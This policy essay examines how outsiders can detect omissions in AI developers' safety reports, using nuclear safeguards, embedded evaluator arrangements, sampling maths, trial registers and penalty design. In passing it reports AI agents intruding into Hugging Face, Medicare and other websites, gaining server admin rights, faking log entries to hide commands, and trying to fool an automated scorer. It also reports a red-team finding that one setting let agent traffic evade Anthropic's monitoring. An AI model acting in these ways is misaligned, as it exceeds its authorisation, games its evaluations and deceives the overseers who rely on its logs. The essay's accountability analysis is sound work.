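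The voluntary commitments of 2023 are a discouraging precedent. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that Google and Salesforce published updates on their own progress. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep to the commitments, only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A government review of the Accord that collected similar company updates would add little to what the companies had already chosen to disclose.

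### What a believable review would contain

A government review of the Accord would first have to define a breach. The term "robust" is too vague for anyone to prove that a company's controls fell short. The promise that models won't enter systems in unintended ways is too strict if read literally, because a single incident would break it. Reviewers could reasonably decide that a company keeps the commitment if it catches and repairs such incidents quickly, but they should publish that rule before they look at the evidence. Otherwise they could choose the definition that gives the answer their superiors want.

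The review should then give a separate finding for each of the six companies on each of the five December milestones, 30 in total. Reviewers should write "not assessed" for any they couldn't assess. They could accurately write in a summary that the companies had met "nearly all" of the milestones even if one company had failed to hire an auditor, which that company's customers would want to know.

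Reviewers should also compare their findings with the public record. They could list every relevant incident a company has admitted and explain whether it counts as a breach. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, happened around August, but the company disclosed it ten days after signing the Accord. A reviewer could fairly decide that the incident came too early to be a breach. Leaving it out without explanation would suggest that the reviewers hadn't looked, or that they preferred not to mention it. Acknowledged violations matter most here because they are already public, so the government has little reason to omit them on grounds of secrecy.

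Readers also need to know what the reviewers saw, because an auditor's full report is better evidence than a company's summary of it. The review should state which documents each company supplied, which it refused, and whether the reviewers could question staff. If the review reports 12 unauthorised intrusions, it should also report how many agent runs the company searched to find them.

For classified material, the government could attach an index like the one it gave Protect Democracy, listing the length of each withheld passage and the reason for withholding it. The unclassified review could still state whether the classified material changed any of the 30 findings. The public can't determine this if they know only that a classified annex may exist, as with the State Department's arms control reports.

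Finally, the review should name the officials outside the reviewing body who saw a draft, and disclose any findings that changed afterwards and why. This would address much of the concern about CAISI's informal reports to the White House. Sending the reviewers' original findings to Congress at the same time would make the disclosure harder to fake.

Congress could instead ask GAO for the review, since GAO doesn't answer to the president and already publishes companies' objections with its own replies. But from January it would work for a Congress whose new leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and might be pleased to find that Trump's Accord had failed. Its review would therefore need to record the promises companies kept as carefully as the ones they broke.

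## How outsiders can find what a report leaves out

A reviewer can check each sentence in a safety report against the evidence for it, but an omitted fact leaves no sentence to check. GAO's remedy is to compare the report with the whole file behind it. This works only if the file is complete, and outsiders can't assume that an AI developer's records are. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem since 1991.

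### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors used to concentrate on declared facilities. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the flaw in this approach became evident in 1991, when Iraq's undeclared nuclear activities were discovered.

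According to the IAEA, Iraq's reactor fuel was under safeguards before the Gulf War. One of the inspectors' first tasks after the war was to trace a suspected uranium enrichment programme. They could have accounted for every declared item without learning anything about that programme.

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies affirmed that inspectors must verify both that a state hasn't diverted its declared material (correctness) and that it has no undeclared material or activities (completeness). By 1995 the agency described its purpose as verifying "the correctness and completeness of States’ declarations", in a proposal quoted in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013).

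Lawyers disagree about whether the basic agreement allowed this. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) argues that this broke with what states and IAEA officials had understood before the war. European delegations limited the inspectors' access when states negotiated the standard agreement in 1970 and 1971.

A duty to verify that a report is complete achieves little without access. In an interview published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, one of the Iraq inspectors says he had "dream conditions for verification" because the Security Council's ceasefire resolution gave his team much wider powers than an ordinary agreement does. The inspectors also needed to know where to look. National governments supplied what little anyone knew about Iraq's secret work, and they passed on edited versions of it.

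AI evaluators have no equivalent of a ceasefire resolution that compels access, so they can see a developer's records only if the developer agrees. They must get their other leads from victims, whistleblowers or the open web.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The nearest thing to such an inspection at an AI company came after the Hugging Face breach, when two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the gaps in their evidence.

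OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days at the end of July. It gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted in a draft that their data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, the researchers would have seen less than a quarter of these transcripts.

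The researchers also used their copy of the message board to check whether their set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the researchers could read a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

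The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had originally reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal a test's solutions. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference matters because a developer that thinks its agents want the solutions will guard those, when it should also protect the scorer.

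The investigation had several blind spots:

- The researchers couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- Some agents had communicated through other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through its software store, but the researchers didn't check this carefully.
- Agents had gained administrator rights over the servers running the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages, but couldn't rule it out.
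- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent had disguised the command it really ran. All the fakes the researchers found were small experiments.

The last two problems don't arise with a dishonest company's paper files. An AI developer could hand over everything it has and still give an incomplete account, because its agents may have tampered with the logs.

Many of the transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), too long to read, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to accept the agents' accounts of what they were doing. Wijk called it "very credulous" in a New York Times story that The Indian Express ran as *After OpenAI’s bots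 went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The newspaper story says the investigation covered only a single week. The agreement excluded the question of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

The Medicare intrusion, for example, happened a week before the agreed period began, and OpenAI had documented it at least three days before the researchers' last visit. The researchers could therefore have done everything right without finding it, and their readers would not have learned of it.

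OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day, says that METR and Redwood Research's assessment informed the company's analysis. This doesn't mean the researchers endorsed the report, because they hadn't seen it and had agreed not to check its claims.

### Who controls publication

METR's visit was an early example of an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its staff, systems or records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how to design one.

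In a pilot at Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the software that monitors the company's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the software mislabel an agent's traffic, which then escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Comparing published documents would not have revealed it. Anthropic hadn't known about the flaw, so the company had not selectively omitted it.

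Charnock and colleagues identify seven design choices:

1. which systems and practices the evaluators examine;
2. how they gather information;
3. how long they stay;
4. when they come;
5. what terms govern access, security, independence and legal protection;
6. what they publish;
7. whom they alert to serious problems.

Timing affects what evaluators can find. A developer that chooses when to invite them may pick a time when it expects a good result. If visits follow a fixed schedule, staff can tidy the records beforehand. Surprise visits would prevent this, but the developer needs time to vet evaluators and arrange secure equipment. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping evaluators in place continuously, which would also let them investigate an incident without negotiating a new agreement.

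Evaluators also need to talk to staff. An employee may remember an incident that nobody wrote down, or describe a procedure differently from the official document. These interviews are less useful if managers choose whom the evaluators meet.

The sixth choice matters most to outside readers, because they won't learn about an omission that evaluators find but can't publish. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade reluctant developers to take part. But if a developer used the clause, readers would have good reason to assume the findings were damaging, since the developer would have seen them and chosen to suppress them.

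Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

Developers have been slow to accept such terms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

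The terms for outside evaluators have varied widely. METR (2026) disclosed the conditions of its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms Anthropic announced in October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms OpenAI agreed to in November with Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception.

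| Assessment in 2026 | What the developer can do to the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal team must approve it | That this condition applied |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | OpenAI can redact anything non-public except the scope and terms | Whether important information is missing |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | Anthropic must approve it | Unclear |
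| METR at Anthropic, October | Anthropic can make narrowly defined redactions but has no veto | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the contents |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |

The August terms worked fairly well, though they looked loose. OpenAI let the researchers quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. The researchers paraphrased other passages and marked each paraphrase, so readers can see where the original wording is missing.

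Under an unusual restriction in its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's memory may be the only evidence of an incident that nobody recorded. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers know that a gap exists.

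### How much a random sample can find

Evaluators who can't read every log can read a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of a developer's logs contain an unreported incident. The chance that one randomly chosen log contains no incident is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them all contain none is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one incident is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If one log in 1,000 contains an incident, evaluators who read 3,000 logs chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,000) of finding at least one. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction f of the logs contain an incident, evaluators need to read about 3/f logs for a 95 per cent chance, however many logs the developer has.

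Reading a random sample of transcripts makes large incidents easy to find. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. If it launched 30,000, the 1,200 agents on the message board were 4 per cent of the total, and someone reading 74 random transcripts would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from that group.

An incident involving a single agent, like the Medicare intrusion, is almost impossible to find by reading logs at random. If only one of a billion logs records the incident, evaluators would have to read 950 million of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. They would do better to search for signs of trouble, such as connections to government websites. But a targeted search finds only what its designers thought to look for. OpenAI's first search for signs of intrusion missed most of the transcripts that the researchers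 later received.

Finding no incidents in a sample also doesn't rule out a large number of them overall. If evaluators read 3,000 random logs and find no incidents, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one log in 1,000 contains one. A billion logs could still contain almost a million incidents.

The formula holds only if readers recognise every incident they see and the sample comes from all the logs. If readers notice only half of the incidents in the logs they read, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 3,000 logs falls from 95 to 78 per cent. A developer could defeat the method by removing a folder before the evaluators choose their sample, so the evaluators should draw it from the live system themselves. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers could only request data.

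### Comparing independent lists

Outsiders with a second list of incidents can estimate how many a report leaves out, without seeing any internal records, by checking how many incidents appear in both. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose a company lists 40 incidents, outsiders list 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The company has listed 10 of the outsiders' 15 incidents, or two thirds. If it has also listed two thirds of all incidents, its 40 are two thirds of the total, which must be

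40 × 15 / 10 = 60.

The company's list is therefore missing 20 incidents. Outsiders have already found five of these, and the other 15 appear on neither list.

The estimate is rough when the lists are short. If only 8 incidents had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 75, and if 12 had, it would be 50.

It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because some incidents are more conspicuous than others. An incident in which an agent crashes a popular website will probably appear on both lists, while one in which an agent quietly copies a file may appear on neither. Conspicuous incidents increase the overlap and make the company's list look more complete than it is.

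For example, suppose there are really 80 incidents.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| On the company's list | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| On the outsiders' list | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| On both lists | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The company lists 80 per cent of the conspicuous incidents and 40 per cent of the quiet ones, and it lists the same shares of each kind among the incidents that outsiders find. The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 60. But the company's list is missing 40 incidents, twice as many as estimated.

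The order of publication can cause the same error. If a company adds an incident to its list only because outsiders have reported it, the overlap grows and the company looks more thorough than it was. Each side should therefore finalize its list before seeing the other's. The opposite error occurs if outsiders search only for incidents the company hasn't mentioned, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

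Outsiders have now made enough discoveries to start such a list. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the OpenAI agents' posts on the German wiki by searching the open web. According to The Next Web, they had no tip-off and weren't auditing OpenAI's systems. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reports further discoveries by independent researchers. Organisations that suffered an intrusion could add their own records.

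Even a good outside list would miss incidents that leave no trace outside the company, so the estimate can't show how many of those exist. The estimate also requires both lists to count incidents the same way.

### Registering tests in advance

Outsiders can make a better comparison if someone records every test before its result is known. Turner and colleagues (2008) used such a record from medicine in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug, so the FDA's files included trials with disappointing results. Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from those files and looked for them in medical journals.

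| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94 per cent) appeared positive. The FDA had data on 74 trials and judged only 51 per cent of them positive. The drugs' average effect looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

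Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. But they had the full list of trials, so they could measure the bias without knowing anyone's motive.

A similar register for AI would have to record each test before it begins. An entry would identify the exact version of the model, the test, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model, and the score that would trigger a response under the developer's safety framework. The developer would later add the result or explain why it abandoned the test. Someone other than the developer would need to keep the register and date the entries, which could stay sealed if they revealed something dangerous. System cards could then cite the entry numbers so readers could see which registered tests had no published result.

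Such a register would have shown whether Google had finished its dangerous-capability tests by the time it published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It would also expose a developer that ran a test five times and reported only the best run.

The biggest obstacle to registering AI tests in advance is that they are quick. A drug trial needs patients and takes months, so it is hard to run one secretly. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon and register it only if it likes the score. An embedded evaluator could check for this by comparing the dates in the register with those in the developer's logs.

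Developers also run too many tests to register them all, so the register would have to focus on those that inform decisions to release a model or use it internally. It would not list incidents, because they are unplanned.

### The AI Office's requests

A regulator can demand the missing information. In August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, its AI Office began sending requests for information to developers. The Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, so a request puts more pressure on a company than a journalist's question does.

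The AI Office first asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. By the second week of November, the AI Office was analysing their answers.

On Friday 6 November, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents, asking how many had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, but said the reports had given the Commission no overall view. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

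Her account shows why a regulator can't tell from individual incident reports whether any are missing. A regulator that receives five reports, which may all be accurate, doesn't know whether there were five incidents or fifty. When it asks for the total, the company has to commit to a number that others can later disprove. The AI Office could also compare the reports with the cases it found in the press, which would give it the two lists it needs to estimate the total itself.

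Companies can't give the AI Office information they don't have, and Virkkunen acknowledged that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The number of incidents they report will also depend on what the AI Office counts as an incident, and the office hasn't published its questions. Unless it publishes the answers or a summary, the public will know only that the companies replied.

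The Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Greek news site Newsit. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The sources also said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

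In December, a spokesperson said the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. There was still no confirmed investigation or finding that either company had left anything out. Newsit dates the questions about incidents to October, while Virkkunen's account puts them in November. There may have been two sets of questions, or one of the dates may be wrong.

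### Who is fit to audit

ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that several American states have also begun investigations. Even so, most outside checking depends on evaluators whom the developers choose. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the team's members and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article draws these terms from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

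On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he thinks the four groups are good choices but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI itself wrote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in expanding this kind of work over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. An evaluator with a large joint investment at stake has a reason to avoid upsetting its partner, even if its staff do careful work.

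Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem entirely. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing to analyse the data. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A bank examiner doesn't face this pressure, because a bank can't refuse the next inspection.

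Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different reviews. One might hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, or exclude the largest risks from the review's scope.

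Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would probably gain customers if the rules favoured accreditation. Her description of the gap matches the Accord's text, but her solution deserves more caution. Accreditation can show that a firm follows proper procedures and manages conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the firm could find a hidden message board in a software store. Desai says that assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals.

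A developer can also end or decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, and readers may never learn whether an unwelcome finding was the reason. Financial auditing rules partly address this problem by requiring a US-listed company that dismisses its auditor to announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. The Accord requires no such announcement when an AI company replaces its evaluator.

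## What would deter omission

A developer that is tempted to leave an incident out of a report can weigh what it gains from silence against what it risks. Silence might save a contract or avoid a delay to a release. The risk is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the omission. If G is the gain, p the chance of discovery and F the penalty, omission pays when

p × F < G.

Suppose an omission has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, and the developer has $40 billion in worldwide annual sales. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so the expected cost of an omission is at most $200,000, which is less than three minutes of sales. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales, or $1.2 billion. The expected cost is then at most $240 million, which is a little over two days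 of sales.

If the company could save a $50 million contract by staying silent, the European fine would deter it but the Californian one wouldn't. California would need a penalty of more than $250 million to do so.

These figures probably overstate the deterrent. Both fines are maximums, and an authority may discover an omission without punishing it. The developer also chooses what to omit, and some omissions are much less likely to be discovered than others. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing an intrusion into another company's servers, but perhaps a 1 per cent chance of learning that a model hid a mistake during training. With a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the expected cost falls to $10,000 in California and $12 million in Europe.

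### What the penalties cover

| Law | Maximum penalty | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or breaking the developer's own safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Violations of the act, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
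| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027, with audits from 2028) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Violations including a missing document, audit or incident report |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, ignoring a request for information or answering it incompletely, or refusing access to a model for evaluation |

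Legislators in two of these states considered larger fines. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a tenfold cut in New York, from maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, even a $10 million fine would have had an expected cost of only $2 million.

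*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, limits its penalties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

Some selective omissions clearly break SB 53. A large developer must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model, so it can't lawfully leave out unfavourable results. It may redact material for reasons such as trade secrets or security, but it must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as those reasons allow.

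The ban on misleading statements is harder to apply to silence because it requires a statement. It also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it covers only catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework. A developer that said nothing about its agents' use of a dormant wiki might not violate the ban.

According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act banned knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents produced under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions only statements in its summary of the amended law. If the legislature did remove omissions from the ban altogether, the state would have to show that a missing fact made something else the developer wrote misleading.

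The European Commission's *Article 101* comes closest to penalizing selective omission. It allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to the AI Office's requests. It does not cover what a developer publishes in a system card.

According to Mondaq, the first request went out on 29 August 2026, and each request must specify what information the Commission wants and by when. This makes it much easier to prove that an answer is incomplete. For example, a developer may have had no duty to report 20 minor incidents. But if the AI Office asks for the total and the developer answers 40 when its records show 60, the Commission can fine it for omitting those 20.

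### Deception law, securities law and lost trust

The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices. According to a mid-September 2026 explainer from CNA, this could include a company misrepresenting the safety of its AI by concealing known security weaknesses. That power isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so it could cover omissions that SB 53 doesn't. The Justice Department could also try ordinary fraud or securities law if an AI system committed an apparent crime. The explainer names no case in which either agency had taken such action against an AI developer.

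California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach itself, rather than the reporting of it. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are more directly about reporting, but by December the Commission had made no finding against either company. The Cruise case remains the best precedent, since Cruise built an AI driving system and paid both a regulatory and a criminal fine for incomplete crash reports. However, NHTSA had asked for the missing facts on a form, which made the omission easier to prove.

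Securities law adds little for now. Its incident rule covers only listed companies, and only incidents large enough to matter to investors.

Losing its driverless permits also hurt Cruise far more than its fines of about $2.1 million. Developers of large AI models need no comparable permit in the United States. From 2027, they will have to file a disclosure statement to operate in Illinois, but it mostly identifies the company and its owners. In Europe, the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in serious cases, according to Mondaq. A company with $40 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in the EU, would lose about $670 million from a one-month ban on all its models there.

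Customers could punish a developer by leaving, but they need a better alternative. When several leading developers admit to similar incidents in the same year, a customer angry with one may find little reason to trust another. The employees who decide what to disclose may worry more about their own jobs than about losing customers. Eleven people involved in briefing regulators left Cruise, and those departures may deter a manager more than a fine the company would pay.

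### Whether a written record is enough

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, are more optimistic. They discuss models that developers use for their own research and engineering, and that outsiders usually can't test. They concede that a developer could understate the risks if nobody can check its report, but they think developers "face only weak incentives to mislead", because SB 53 makes them publish how they manage these risks. Regulators can use that written record if a developer's claims later turn out to be incomplete or misleading.

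A written record can make a penalty more likely after someone discovers an omission, but it does much less to help anyone discover it. It is also better evidence against a false statement than against an omission, which leaves no sentence to disprove. A developer worried about its record therefore has a reason to write less or to write vaguely.

The paper appeared in April 2026, before most of that year's disclosures, so those disclosures are a rough test of the claim. Some fit it well. Anthropic published its three intrusions within about two weeks of finding them, and OpenAI told Services Australia about a breach that might otherwise have stayed secret. But OpenAI knew about the German wiki for weeks and decided not to disclose it, and Google disclosed Gemini's intrusions after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked about them.

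The written record helped in the wiki case, but it put no visible pressure on OpenAI until outside researchers published the wiki posts. Readers could then see how little OpenAI's August post had told them about its agents' messages. Twelve days after the researchers published, OpenAI announced its new disclosure process.

I think the evidence supports the narrower claim that developers have good reason to avoid statements outsiders can disprove. It doesn't show that their reasons to leave things out are weak. The cases don't test this directly, because none involved the kind of report that Charnock and colleagues propose.

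The proposal to have every developer answer a fixed list of questions might help more than the written record does. The questions include what share of changes to a developer's training process a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to get its models to fool its monitoring. Developers would answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Because the list is fixed, readers could see which questions a developer skipped. But the list includes no question about how many incidents occurred, and it would need one to expose the omissions discussed here.

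### Employees who know

A developer that hides an incident has to rely on everyone who knows about it to keep quiet. If ten employees know and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, which is twice the chance of discovery assumed above.

However, employees don't decide independently, because they hear the same explanations from the same managers and fear the same consequences. At Cruise, 109 people attended leadership meetings where staff discussed the dragging, yet the California DMV learned about it from another government agency.

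SB 53 tries to make speaking up safer by protecting employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer had violated the transparency law or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

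Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give monthly updates to employees who use it, and share each quarter's complaints with officers and directors, except any whom a complaint accuses. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

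These protections leave several gaps:

- The California committee's list of amendments includes the removal of contractors from whistleblower protection.
- Employees in other jobs don't get the new rights, though California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report violations.
- Nobody gets protection under SB 53 for telling a journalist or an outside researcher.
- An employee who knows about a worrying but harmless incident may have no violation to report. An engineer who knew about the wiki might have qualified only by reasonably believing that OpenAI had published something misleading about catastrophic risk.

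Lawyers may also disagree about what a successful whistleblower can win. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief under SB 53 as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. But SB 53's remedies are cumulative with those in other state laws, so an employee may be able to claim damages elsewhere. SB 53 offers no reward, and recovering legal costs may not be enough for someone who expects to lose a well-paid career.

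Secrecy agreements limit the other ways omitted information could come out. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. It doesn't stop developers from forbidding those employees to talk to the press, and it doesn't release contractors from their agreements. Even if an employee speaks freely to an evaluator, the information may not reach the public, as Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI illustrate.

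Whistleblower protection also varies by state. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that Illinois requires a similar internal channel and lets employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The National Law Review had reported that the earlier version of New York's law banned retaliation.

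### When penalties discourage looking

A developer can't report incidents it hasn't found, and heavy penalties may make it prefer not to find them. Suppose a thorough review of its logs has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious incident, and reporting the incident would cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales.

If the only penalty for hiding the incident is California's, a developer that cares only about money will hide it, at an expected cost of $200,000. The expected cost of the review is 30 per cent of that, or $60,000. With the European fine, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $240 million, so the developer will report it and lose $20 million. This raises the expected cost of the review to $6 million. The larger fine therefore makes developers more likely to report an incident they find, but also gives them a much stronger reason not to carry out the review.

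The example leaves out the benefits of looking, such as fixing a flaw before it causes a worse incident. But evidence from other industries supports the concern. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear someone will use it in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues worry that pressure to publish will discourage developers from examining their practices closely.

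Badly designed reporting duties make omission worse. Arnold and Llerena point out that if developers must report only when they carry out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, they can avoid reporting by skipping assessments. SB 53 has some of this weakness. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses less has less to report. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing those risks, which sets a minimum, but each developer writes its own framework.

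### What aviation does differently

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their best example of reporting without punishment is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it has NASA, which has no power over them, collect the reports and remove details that could identify who filed them. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports in enforcement. Since 1975 the system has received more than two million reports, including information that officials couldn't get elsewhere.

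Airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest governments may need separate systems for the two purposes.

Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined a railway version of the aviation system, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might also stay out. Wei and Heim note that developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information and have almost no labour unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes. Even if a regulator learns a lot from a confidential report, customers and other readers of public safety reports learn nothing from it unless someone publishes a summary.

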